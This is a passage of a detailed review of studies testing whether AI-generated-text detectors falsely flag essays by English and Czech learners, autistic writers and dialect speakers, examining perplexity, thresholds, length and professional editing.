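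Their remedy was to put an unrelated passage in front of each text, which gives the program more points to sample, and to average the results over several such passages. The standard deviation for human stories fell to 0.79, and the detector then caught 32.9% of the machine stories at the same false positive rate. On texts cut to 50 tokens, the padding raised the AUROC from about 0.65 to about 0.8. Many of the original detector's errors on short texts therefore came from the measurement and had little to do with the writer's vocabulary.

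### Essays by learners of English

The main test of the detector's fairness used essays that learners wrote for TOEFL practice. Tulchinskii and colleagues set the detector's threshold on different text, the introductions of Wikipedia articles. They chose the threshold at which it wrongly flagged human introductions as often as it missed ChatGPT's, which was 26.8% of the time.

The embedding-based detector flagged 26% of the TOEFL essays, while OpenAI's detector flagged 58% and GPTZero 52%. All the other detectors in the Stanford test had flagged more than 26% too. The new detector also caught more ChatGPT essays than OpenAI's detector and GPTZero did, including those ChatGPT had been told to write with simpler or more complex words, so its lower rate didn't come from labeling almost everything human.

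The results don't support the claim by Tulchinskii and colleagues, in their discussion of limitations, that their tool works "without discriminating non-native speakers". The detector flagged fewer than 1% of the native speakers' essays, so a learner was still at least 26 times as likely to be falsely accused. Halving the error is a real gain, but a gap of about 25 percentage points between the groups remained.

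Vocabulary may explain some of the errors, given what Pedashenko and colleagues found about repetition. The 2023 paper doesn't test this, because it reports neither the lexical diversity of the essays nor their average dimensions. Length may also contribute. Turnitin says the TOEFL essays were under 150 words. If so, their scores would vary widely, and more of them would fall below any threshold set under the average.

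Spelling may have helped the American children with other detectors, but it is a less likely cause here. When Pedashenko and colleagues shuffled the inner letters of every word, the median dimension under RoBERTa barely changed, from 9.11 to 9.14. However, they shuffled every copy of a word in the same way, while a child may misspell the same word in several ways.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to improve the TOEFL essays. Their detector then flagged 7.7% of the essays, down from 26%, while the share flagged by GPTZero fell to 19% and the share flagged by OpenAI's detector fell to about 4%. Richer vocabulary could explain the drop, as it could in the Stanford rewriting experiment. But GPT-4's own prose may also have a high dimension, in which case the detector passed the essays as human because a newer model had rewritten them.

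### Newer models and other languages

In the newest test, reported in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried the dimension detector on 16 sets of texts that varied in subject, language, generating model and writing task. Its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 and was below 0.6 on 13 of them, which is little better than guessing. Machine text still had the lower average dimension when they measured Wikipedia texts with a different estimator and a Llama model. Two groups can differ on average but overlap so much that the score is very weak evidence about any one writer.

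The embeddings contain far more evidence than this one number. Quaremba and colleagues trained simple classifiers that draw a single straight boundary through the embeddings, and the better of their two versions had an AUROC of about 0.90 or higher on all 16 sets. They did not report its results on learners' essays, so we can't tell whether it would mislabel plain human writing less often.

A threshold that suits English can also be useless in another language. Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues (2024), in *Counter Turing Test (CT²)*, measured news articles in Hindi and found that the human-written ones had dimensions of only 6 to 7. A detector using the illustrative threshold of 8.25 would label nearly all of them machine-made. A separate threshold for Hindi would solve only part of the problem, because articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard had dimensions similar to the human ones. Only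 the articles by Google's smaller Gemma models had clearly different dimensions.

Some of the original researchers found that a newer model, GPT-4o, reversed the pattern in English, with its texts tending to have higher dimensions than human ones. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* that the detector "completely fails to deal with GPT-4o". They suspect a hidden watermark but have no proof of one. In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, which used other kinds of text and a Llama model, GPT-4o's short texts still scored slightly lower than human ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66.

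Where the order does reverse, a detector that kept its 2023 threshold would classify most of GPT-4o's prose as human. It would still flag the same quarter of the TOEFL essays, because their dimensions haven't changed.

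## Larger tests on school essays, exam essays and online posts

Since the Stanford test, researchers have run detectors on tens of thousands of exam essays, school essays and online posts. Some detectors flagged learners of English about as often as native speakers, while others flagged learners far more often. Hardly any of the researchers measured vocabulary, so most of the evidence about it comes from whose writing the detectors misclassified.

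### Detectors trained on exam essays

The strongest evidence against a general bias comes from ETS, which runs the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. In 2024 Yang Jiang, Jiangang Hao, Michael Fauss and Chen Li of ETS published *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* in *Computers & Education*. They took 10,000 essays by GRE candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT, covering 50 exam questions, then trained classifiers on some of the essays and tested them on the rest. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) report in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* that the best classifier was right nearly 100% of the time and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

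The ETS classifiers used perplexity under GPT-2, and many of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested probably did too. A detector can therefore use perplexity without penalizing learners. The ETS team combined perplexity with measures from e-rater, an automated essay-scoring program. In the later study by Zu and colleagues, those measures included word length, word frequency and errors in grammar and usage. ChatGPT makes few such errors, so a learner's mistakes may have counted as evidence of a human author even where plain words made the essay predictable.

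The training data probably mattered too. It included thousands of real GRE essays, some by non-native speakers, and ChatGPT's essays for the same exam. A detector used by a teacher has usually not been trained on essays for the assignment. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, calls the ETS setting "highly simplified and contrived" and points out that the team tested only detectors it had built. Emi writes for Pangram, which sells a detector, but the objection is sound. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, concludes only that carefully developed detectors "do not necessarily bias against non-native English speakers". The ETS study shows that developers can avoid the bias, but not that commercial developers have done so.

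People who apply to graduate school in English may also have larger vocabularies than the students who posted practice essays on a Chinese forum. Zu and colleagues studied a case more like the TOEFL essays, using 20 questions from an English proficiency test that gives candidates ten minutes to write at least 100 words. They trained eight detectors and ran each on 1,000 human essays that weren't in its training data. The worst detector flagged 41 essays as machine-written and the best flagged one.

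Those essays were short and written for an English proficiency test, yet the false positive rate never exceeded 4.1%. Zu and colleagues had added typing errors to about 3.5% of the words in the machine essays, so perfect spelling couldn't have identified them. The study included no native speakers, so it can't compare their false positive rate with that of non-native speakers. It does show that a detector need not mistake short essays by people with limited English for machine text if it was trained on similar essays.

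### Turnitin's test and the 300-word limit

Turnitin answered the Stanford study in 2023 with a test of its own detector. Turnitin's David Adamson sampled up to 2,000 texts by learners and up to 2,000 by native speakers in each of two length ranges, 150 to 300 words and at least 300 words. For the longer texts, Turnitin reports a small gap that isn't statistically significant. Emi gives the false positive rates as 1.4% for learners and 1.3% for native speakers. If each group had the full 2,000 texts, chance could shift that difference by about 0.7 percentage points either way, so a gap close to the 56 points in the Stanford test is implausible for this detector on these texts.

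The gap was larger on the shorter texts, and the false positive rate was significantly above Turnitin's target of 1%. The company had already raised its product's minimum text length to 300 words. It attributes the bias to short texts, which it says contain too little evidence to judge.

Turnitin sells the detector, chose the texts and published the result on its own blog, so the finding needs independent confirmation. In *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, Ardito (2023) knew of no studies on the question besides this one and Stanford's, and concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to say detectors had such a bias. Emi, who has the same commercial interest, has since reported an even lower false positive rate for Pangram: 0.032% on 25,021 texts by learners, or about eight texts. Both companies say they include second-language writing in their training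 data.

Turnitin's result may be due to the writers' level of English rather than the length of their texts. A learner who writes 400 words on a set question probably knows more English than one who stops at 160. By leaving out the short texts, Turnitin may also have left out many of the writers with the smallest vocabularies. Cutting the long texts to 200 words and scoring them again would have shown whether length or the writer's English made the difference.

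### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of detectors that anyone can inspect. They collected 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. They ran 16 detectors, some of them variants of the same system, and set each threshold at the point where false positives and misses were equally common on a validation sample.

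They then fitted a regression for each detector to predict its errors from the student's gender, race, economic status and status as an English learner. The regressions also included the essay's length and perplexity, to separate their effects from those of the student's background. With those factors held constant, ten detectors were significantly more likely to flag English learners' essays, two were less likely to, and four showed no clear difference.

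A sample this large can make a tiny effect statistically significant. Stowe and colleagues therefore calculated how much of each regression's explanatory power came from learner status, and treated anything above 5% as meaningful. Only four detectors showed an effect of learner status that was both statistically significant and above 5%: BiScope's essay version, Ghostbuster, DeTeCtive's MAGE version and ZipPy. The table compares them with three detectors that were better at catching machine text.

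| Detector | AUROC on school essays | How much higher learners scored on average | Learner status as a share of explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.001 | 0.04% |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 0.047 | 0.86% |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.010 | 0.53% |
| BiScope (Essay) | 0.805 | 0.016 | 5.25% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 0.143 | 6.50% |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.477 | 0.180 | 79.12% |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | 0.135 | 14.84% |

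The three detectors with the widest gaps were poor at detecting machine text, and two of them did worse than guessing. Detectors with a higher AUROC tended to show less bias of any kind, with a correlation of about −0.49. With only 16 detectors, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about once in 18 tries, so the pattern is only suggestive.

ZipPy's errors are the easiest to connect with vocabulary. It measures how well a text compresses when added to a sample of machine writing, and repeated words make any text compress better, so a learner who reuses the same few words would get a more machine-like score. Its AUROC of 0.262 means it usually rated human essays as more machine-like than machine essays. This fits Creanga and Dinu's finding with gzip that machine text can be less repetitive than human text. ZipPy may therefore penalize a limited vocabulary, even though compressing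 well wasn't a sign of machine text in these essays.

For the other detectors, the study can't show whether vocabulary was the cause, because Stowe and colleagues didn't measure it and their regressions hold perplexity constant. If simple words lead to false positives by making a text predictable, holding predictability constant removes part of that effect. The remaining learner result must come from something their perplexity measure doesn't capture, such as essay structure, repetition or typical mistakes.

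The results for economic status don't fit a simple vocabulary explanation. Fast-DetectGPT and BiScope were more likely to flag students who were not economically disadvantaged. If poorer students use a narrower range of words on average, a detector that penalizes plain vocabulary should flag them more often, as Ghostbuster did. Race further complicates the explanation, since seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than everyone else, while only one flagged White learners significantly more often. But the data had 9,443 essays from non-White learners and only 1,221 from White learners, so a gap of the same size would be harder to establish for White learners.

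### Dialect, slang and age

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four of the same detectors on a wider range of writing. They work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector. Their benchmark pairs 208,166 human texts with machine-written versions and covers seven kinds of bias: demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, topic and political leaning. They used each detector's default threshold.

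The main score in BAID is recall on human texts, the share of them that a detector recognized as human. The false positive rate is 100% minus this recall.

| Human texts | Flagged by Desklib | Flagged by RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| School essays by English learners | 23% | 37% |
| School essays by other students | 15% | 35% |
| School essays, grade 8 | 11% | 43% |
| School essays, grade 12 | 7% | 27% |
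| Blog posts by teenagers | 8% | 69% |
| Blog posts by people in their forties | 20% | 74% |

The school essays fit the vocabulary hypothesis, since both detectors flagged learners and younger students more often. The blog posts are evidence against it. Desklib flagged bloggers in their forties more than twice as often as teenagers, and a detector called E5 flagged 72% of the older group's posts and 45% of the teenagers'. Adults in their forties presumably know more words than teenagers, so a small vocabulary is unlikely to explain why they were flagged more often. The reason may be that they write more formally or about different things.

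The dialect results are harder to interpret because the three sets of texts came from different collections and include tweets and text messages, which are far shorter than essays. Desklib flagged 80% of texts in African American Vernacular English, 74% of those in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and 65% of those in standard American English. E5 flagged 29%, 65% and 3%, respectively. Desklib flagged most texts even in standard American English, so it is failing on this kind of text whatever the dialect.

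Slang caused even more errors. Desklib flagged 88% of human sentences written in the style of Gen Z internet talk, although slang is neither plain nor bookish. The sentences were probably too short to judge and unlike the texts developers usually train detectors on. Basu and colleagues also tested standard English versions, but their published scores for these contradict one another, so the benchmark gives no reliable figure for the effect of formality.

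ZipPy's results varied widely with the type of text. It flagged 83% of the learners' school essays and 77% of the other students', but at most 2% of the dialect texts. ZipPy relies on compression, which needs repetition, and a text message is too short to contain much of it.

### The audit that measured vocabulary

Unlike the tests described so far, the one by Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* measured vocabulary. They counted the words that occur exactly once in a text and those that occur exactly twice. "The dog saw the dog" has one word of the first kind, "saw", and two of the second, "the" and "dog". They grouped scientific abstracts by these counts and checked how well a simple classifier did on each group. The classifier used each word's rank and probability under a language model.

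The classifier did best on texts with a narrow vocabulary and struggled with rich, varied ones. At first sight this is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of texts given a label that deserve it, with recall R, the share of texts deserving the label that get it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 score can measure how well a classifier detects machine texts, how well it recognizes human texts, or an average of the two. Doughman and colleagues don't state which one they used for the vocabulary groups. If the scores cover human texts, the classifier was good at recognizing human writing with a narrow vocabulary, which would count against the hypothesis. If they cover machine texts, a high score can occur with any false positive rate. Suppose a group has 90 machine texts and 10 human ones, and the classifier labels all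 100 as machine-made. Precision is 0.9, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.95, even though all 10 human texts are false positives.

The word counts are also raw totals, so some of the texts with a "narrow vocabulary" may just have been short.

When Doughman and colleagues trained the classifier on scientific abstracts and ran it on student essays, it missed more machine essays as the text became easier to read. It had trouble recognizing human essays at every level of difficulty, and there is no sign that easier text raised the false positive rate. The audit's summary describes detectors as "particularly susceptible to misclassify easy-to-read texts", which is easy to misread as a warning that people who write plainly are more likely to be flagged.

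Another version of the classifier made its worst mistakes on complex human prose. On scientific abstracts, its score for human texts fell to zero as sentences grew longer and names became more frequent, while its score for machine texts was almost perfect. It was evidently labeling nearly all such abstracts as machine-made. This version performed barely better than guessing overall, so the result is weak evidence about good detectors, but it shows that a detector can flag long, dense sentences as machine-made as readily as plain ones.

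### Reddit posts by autistic writers

Like learners, autistic students and academics have reported false accusations. Summer Chambers and Matthew Kelley of George Mason University wrote *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* after such reports. Diagnostic manuals call autistic language "repetitive" and "formal", among other things, and either trait might make writing look machine-made.

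Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They ran the posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector, one of the seven in the Stanford test. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The difference was statistically significant after they adjusted for length, perplexity and other features.

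Posts with low perplexity were more likely to be false positives, as the vocabulary hypothesis predicts. But average perplexity was nearly equal in the two groups, and slightly higher in the autism forums, so it can't explain why the detector flagged posts from those forums more often.

Post length could also have explained the gap, since the posts from the general forums were much longer and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with 33,216 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% compared with 1.2%. Perplexity no longer predicted which posts the detector flagged, which suggests that its effect in the first test came partly from the shorter posts.

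Something other than length or perplexity must separate the groups, but the study doesn't identify it. Chambers and Kelley suggest comparing the words and constructions that are common in each set of forums. Subject matter could also contribute, because one group often discusses autism and the other doesn't. The grouping is also rough, because some people who post in the autism forums aren't autistic and some who post in the general forums are. Errors of that kind would usually make a real gap look smaller.

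This detector is so old that its false positive rates are weak evidence about the products universities buy now. It may still be in use, though. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried another free detector and got the same scores for the same texts, to two decimal places. They suspect that some websites run OpenAI's old model behind the scenes.

### Why the studies disagree

Training on learners' essays worked for ETS, but it doesn't make every kind of detector accurate. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) used 1,426 essays by German and Spanish speakers, from beginners to near-native writers. The researchers gave three detectors three-quarters of the essays, along with an equal number of machine texts, and tested them on the remaining quarter. Binoculars was right 68% of the time, Fast-DetectGPT 72%, and their own detector, DivEye, 82%. If those figures cover only human essays,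 as the description suggests, Binoculars mislabeled almost a third of them.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT reduce a text to a single score, so the learners' essays could help only in choosing a threshold. No threshold separates human from machine texts well where their scores overlap. DivEye uses several measures of how surprise varies through a text, and the ETS classifiers used even more information. ETS also had machine answers to the same kinds of exam question, whereas the machine texts in the DivEye test came from a general collection.

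The threshold for flagging a text can greatly change the result. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large benchmark for detectors. GLTR, a detector based on token statistics, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. For Fast-DetectGPT, the rate fell from 23.2% to 1.7%. The gap in flagging rates between two groups of writers can't be wide when a detector flags nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

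The threshold probably explains why Desklib looks biased in one study and fair in another. Basu and colleagues used its default setting and found that it flagged 23% of learners and 15% of other students. Stowe and colleagues set their own threshold, which gave a false positive rate of about 2% on a comparable set of school essays, and found almost no gap between the two groups. Both teams used essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of American school essays. They may have used different versions of the detector, but the threshold is the most obvious difference.

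Short texts make errors more likely, but length doesn't determine which writers are affected. Turnitin's gap was larger below 300 words, yet Zu and colleagues had few false positives on essays that could be as short as 100 words. They had trained their detectors on essays that were just as short. A detector trained mainly on longer texts has to judge a short one on little evidence and without suitable examples to compare it with.

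The choice of comparison group also matters. Stowe and colleagues compared learners with other American students writing similar persuasive essays, a much closer match than TOEFL candidates and eighth-graders. Li and Wan found that detectors were often least accurate for native speakers. Binoculars, for example, was 90% accurate for native speakers and about 95% accurate for most levels of learner. But 92% of the texts in that study were machine-generated, many of them with instructions to imitate a particular kind of writer. The accuracy for native speakers therefore mostly measures how well a detector catches machine text that imitates them. Only 73 of the study's 2,569 human writers were native speakers.

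## Czech essays, where grammar errors offset limited vocabulary

Adnan Al Ali, Jindřich Helcl and Jindřich Libovický found that learners' writing in Czech is less predictable than native speakers' writing. It would have to be more predictable for predictability to explain why detectors flag learners. The researchers, who presented their results at a student research workshop in March 2026, argue that a limited vocabulary lowers the entropy of learners' writing while grammar errors raise it, so how predictable the writing is depends on which effect is larger.

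### How an error can cancel out plain words

This example shows both effects on one sentence, treating each word as one token and using invented probabilities.

| Sentence | Surprise in bits | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| My sister bakes rye bread | 2, 4, 6, 5, 1 | 3.6 | 12.1 |
| My sister makes good bread | 2, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| My sister make good bread | 2, 4, 9, 3, 2 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

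Plainer words lower the entropy from 3.6 to 3.0, but leaving one letter off "makes" raises it to 4.0. A detector that flags any perplexity below 10 would flag only the second sentence, which is plain and grammatically correct.

Grammar errors also raise surprisal in real models. In Cong's *Demystifying large language models in second language development research* (2025), changing "are" to "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" raised the sentence's surprisal under GPT-2 from 38.88 to 42.76.

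Misspellings raise entropy because of how models split words into tokens. The first token of a word is often hard to predict, but the rest are usually easy, as "arrow" is after "sp" in "sparrow". Al Ali and colleagues examined learners' essays token by token and found that in misspelled words, even the later tokens have low probability.

### Entropy in the Czech essays

The main comparison used 450 essays by learners who had studied Czech for at least two years and 450 by native pupils, from fifth grade to the end of secondary school. Al Ali and colleagues matched the two sets by file size. They measured entropy with Llama 3.2 1B because GPT-2 handles Czech badly. They left out the first 50 tokens of each essay because a model has little context for predicting them.

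The learners' essays had an average entropy of 3.48, compared with 3.19 for the native pupils' essays. In the Stanford test's English essays, the learners had the lower average, 2.50 compared with 2.99 for the American eighth-graders. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexities are about 32 and 24 in Czech and about 12 and 20 in English. The figures aren't comparable across languages, because a model that is worse at predicting Czech will give any Czech text a higher entropy.

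With 450 essays in each set, the Czech difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two sets' scores overlap a great deal. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen essay by a learner would be less predictable than one by a native pupil about two times in three.

Al Ali and colleagues also compared 29 essays by proficient learners with 29 by native students aged 16 to 18. Average entropy was 2.97 for the proficient learners and 2.85 for the native students, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Entropy was much lower among proficient learners than among the other learners, as one would expect if proficient learners make fewer errors.

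English learners' writing seems to become less predictable as they improve, whereas Czech learners' writing became more predictable. Tang and van Hell (2024), in *Learning to Write Rationally*, used GPT-2 to compare the predictability of 11,000 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages with that of 400 essays by native English speakers. The learners' writing was more predictable, and the estimated gap was more than twice as large for the lowest-scoring group as for the highest.

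### Whether Czech grammar explains the difference

Al Ali and colleagues suggest that errors matter more in Czech because its word endings are complex. The noun "manželka" (wife), for example, becomes "manželkou" in "with my wife", and every noun has a set of such forms. Error counts from related essay collections give this some support. *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (Náplava, Straka and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in 25.16% of the tokens in learners' essays and 5.81% in essays by native pupils. In the collections of English learners' writing that it lists for comparison, the rate is between 6.6% and 14.1%.

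Word endings may not be the main cause of those errors, though. Of the roughly 20,800 errors that Náplava and colleagues sorted by type, only about 6% were wrong forms of the right word. Missing or wrong accent marks made up 17%, and punctuation errors, often misplaced commas, made up 23%. The count includes errors by native pupils and people commenting online, so word endings may cause a larger share of the learners' errors. The learners' level probably also matters. Russian has endings much like those of Czech, but the error rate in a collection of Russian essays was only 6.4%, and some of the essay writers had grown up hearing Russian at home.

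Errors may also outweigh limited vocabulary in English, depending on who the learners are compared with. Cong compared paragraphs by Chinese learners of English with paragraphs by native speakers in their final year of an English degree. The learners' writing was more surprising under four of six models, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of those four. In a second comparison, which used 37 paragraphs by each group from a collection of college writing, the learners' paragraphs were clearly more surprising under four of five models, including GPT-2. These results conflict with those of Tang and van Hell, so the difference between English and Czech doesn't fully explain whether vocabulary or errors have the stronger effect.

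In the Stanford test, the American children's misspellings may have made the learners' writing look more predictable by comparison, but native English majors make few mistakes. The Czech native pupils may fall between these two groups, but the sets also differ in topic and age, which could raise or lower entropy.

The vocabulary part of the explanation is less certain because Al Ali and colleagues didn't measure vocabulary in the Czech essays and infer its effect mainly from the English results. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-native English Writers*, the perplexity of the American essays fell after ChatGPT simplified them. This supports the inference, although ChatGPT's own style may have contributed to the drop. The token-by-token analysis shows that errors raise entropy, but it doesn't show by how much over a whole essay.

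Náplava and colleagues have published human-corrected versions of many essays by learners and native pupils, so researchers could test this directly by measuring each essay's entropy before and after correction. If errors offset the learners' limited vocabulary, the learners' corrected essays should be more predictable than the corrected native ones.

### Three detectors and no consistent bias

Al Ali and colleagues trained two classifiers on Czech newspapers, magazines and books, paired with GPT-4o's continuations of the same texts. One was a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the words in a text and how often each appears, giving less weight to words that appear in most texts. The other was RobeCzech, a Czech language model based on RoBERTa. The researchers also tested a commercial detector, Plagramme, which gives each sentence a probability of being machine-written. They averaged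 these probabilities to score each essay.

The table shows the share of human essays that each detector flagged. For Plagramme, the researchers drew 100 essays at random from each of the two large sets.

| Human essays | Naive Bayes | RobeCzech | RobeCzech with added noise | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 by learners | 8.7% | 47.6% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| 450 by native pupils | 6.2% | 28.4% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
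| 29 by proficient learners | 24.1% | 89.7% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| 29 by native students aged 16–18 | 24.1% | 62.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |

The naive Bayes result is the most relevant to vocabulary because this detector uses only the words in an essay. It ignores words that weren't in its training data, including most misspellings, so the learners' errors did little to prevent their essays from being flagged. Even so, it flagged only slightly more of the learners' essays than of the native pupils', and the difference could easily be chance. The learners' choice of words in Czech evidently wasn't much more like GPT-4o's than the native pupils' was.

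RobeCzech at first seems biased against learners, with a false positive rate of 47.6% for their essays and 28.4% for those of native pupils. Al Ali and colleagues traced this gap to the non-breaking space, an invisible character that keeps two words on the same line. Of all their sets of texts, only the native pupils' essays contained it, and RobeCzech had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the false positive rate for native pupils rose to 57.6%, higher than the learners' rate. They then retrained the detector on texts with random characters and spaces added, so that it would stop relying on such incidental features. The retrained version flagged native pupils' essays about five percentage points more often than learners' essays.

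The original RobeCzech flagged 26 of the 29 essays by proficient learners and 18 of the 29 by older native students. The non-breaking space can't explain this gap, because neither of these two smaller sets contained it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. The gap shrank after the retraining, and naive Bayes flagged seven essays in each set, so the evidence for a bias against proficient learners is weak, though the sets are too small to rule one out.

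### Why the better writers did worse

Both of the researchers' detectors flagged advanced writers more often than weaker ones. The original RobeCzech flagged 89.7% of proficient learners' essays and 47.6% of other learners' essays. Naive Bayes flagged 24.1% and 8.7%, and native writers showed the same pattern. A proficient learner presumably has a larger vocabulary than someone who has studied Czech for two years, so a limited vocabulary can't account for this. The pattern fits the theory that polished prose is more likely to be flagged.

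Lower entropy does not seem to explain these results. The advanced essays were more predictable in both groups, but human-written Wikipedia articles were even more predictable, with an average entropy of 2.4, and the original RobeCzech flagged only 15.2% of them. Averaged across the sets of texts, the correlation between entropy and each detector's scores was between -0.2 and 0.2.

Length may have contributed. Al Ali and colleagues kept only the longer essays by proficient learners and cut every text to at most 512 tokens. The proficient learners' essays then averaged 512 tokens, compared with 342 for the other learners. The type of text also matters. The training data included no human-written student essays, and naive Bayes flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. Results from a detector that fails this badly on unfamiliar writing are poor evidence of how good detectors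 treat advanced writers.

The threshold may explain some of the high rates. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) trained a similar classifier on Kazakh. It separated human from machine text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, yet it flagged 7.6% of human passages at the default threshold of 0.5. Al Ali and colleagues don't describe adjusting their thresholds for student essays. A stricter threshold might have lowered all the rates and changed the size of the gaps.

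Plagramme didn't show this pattern. It flagged none of the proficient learners' essays and one by an older native student. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* reports the opposite pattern in English, where DivEye was better at recognizing advanced learners' essays as human than beginners' essays.

### The TOEFL essays again

Plagramme is also the newer commercial detector that flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays from the Stanford test. It flagged none of the American essays, so all its false positives were essays by learners.

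Perplexity doesn't seem to explain which learners' essays Plagramme flagged. If the detector treated predictable text as machine text, its scores should have risen as entropy fell, giving a clearly negative correlation, but the correlation was between 0 and 0.04. With only 91 essays, the true correlation could be as low as about −0.17, but even that would account for only about 3% of the variation in the scores. Entropy estimates are rough for such short essays, which would weaken any correlation, and Plagramme may use a different model to judge predictability.

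The reasoning behind the original hypothesis therefore fails for at least one detector. The TOEFL essays were more predictable as a group, and Plagramme flagged more of them, but within the group it wasn't more likely to flag the more predictable essays. The group's greater predictability and higher flag rate may occur together without one causing the other. Vocabulary could still matter if Plagramme responds to particular common words or exam phrases. The essays' length could also matter, since Plagramme averages its sentence scores and a short essay has few sentences to average. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the errors to "another factor" but don't identify it.

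Plagramme flagged 2% of the Czech learners' essays and 23.1% of the English TOEFL essays, a difference that is just as hard to explain. If the detector largely ignores entropy, the Czech learners' higher entropy can explain little of it. The Czech essays were also probably longer, and their writers had at least 23 native languages between them, while the TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese forum.

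Plagramme's good results in Czech also rest on small samples. It flagged two of 100 learners' essays and one of 100 native pupils' essays, so the study could easily have missed a true gap of three or four percentage points. Even a detector with a 10% false positive rate would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 29 proficient learners. The researchers chose Plagramme after an informal survey because it did well on the documents they tried, and the company gave them access to a version that isn't open to the public. The results are therefore better evidence of what a good detector can do than of how typical detectors perform.

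Ozaman cites the Czech study as a replication that found no systematic bias, but it's closer to a separate experiment because the language, essays and detectors were mostly new. His own results show that a detector's success in one language can be a poor predictor of its success in another. He tested five public English-trained detectors on Kazakh text written before ChatGPT, and one flagged 81.4% of the human passages. When he reset the detectors' thresholds to flag about 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

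## The same manuscripts before and after professional editing

Differences in genre alone can make a detector look biased against a group of writers. Suppose a detector flags 40% of lab reports and 5% of personal essays, and vocabulary has no effect on its scores. If learners hand in four lab reports for every essay and native speakers hand in four essays for every lab report, the detector will flag 33% of the learners' work and 12% of the native speakers'.

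Park and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. They used 135,389 documents that non-native speakers of English sent to Wordvice, an editing company, between 2018 and 2025. A native-speaking editor revised each document, so the two versions have the same author and content. The Stanford team's rewriting experiments had a similar design but used ChatGPT instead of human editors.

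### An editing company's archive

About 53% of the documents were for academic editing and 38% were for admission applications. The rest were mostly business documents, TOEFL writing and translations. The median length was 950 words. Wordvice's editors follow a 25-page guide with instructions to preserve the author's meaning. They may use AI tools to catch mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation, but not to rewrite anything.

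To measure how heavily an editor revised a document, Park and colleagues added up the deleted and inserted characters and divided the total by the original length. Changing "good" to "excellent" in a 100-character sentence deletes 4 characters and adds 9, which gives a ratio of 13%. The median document had a ratio of 17.5%.

One of the three authors, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which markets its own *AI Detector* by claiming that most detectors can't distinguish formal scholarly writing from machine text. That detector wasn't in the study, so the company benefits if the others look unreliable. But the finding that Wordvice's editing can raise a customer's machine score is poor advertising for the company. Scribbr, a competitor, warns its customers of the same effect on its help page *Can you make my AI-generated text sound more human?*

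### From 0% to 100% on the same texts

Park and colleagues ran 13 public detectors on both versions of each document, all with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each detector flagged. Almost all of these documents predate ChatGPT, so nearly every flag is a false positive. The last column gives the effect of editing on the score over all eight years, relative to how much the scores vary. By convention, an effect smaller than 0.2 in either direction has little practical importance.

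| Detector | Family | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.24 |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.16 |
| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.40 |
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.30 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% | +0.18 |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% | +0.24 |
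| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.16 |
| DivEye | Zero-shot | 0.4% | 0.6% | +0.15 |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% | −0.45 |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% | +0.05 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% | +0.09 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% | −0.31 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% | −0.24 |

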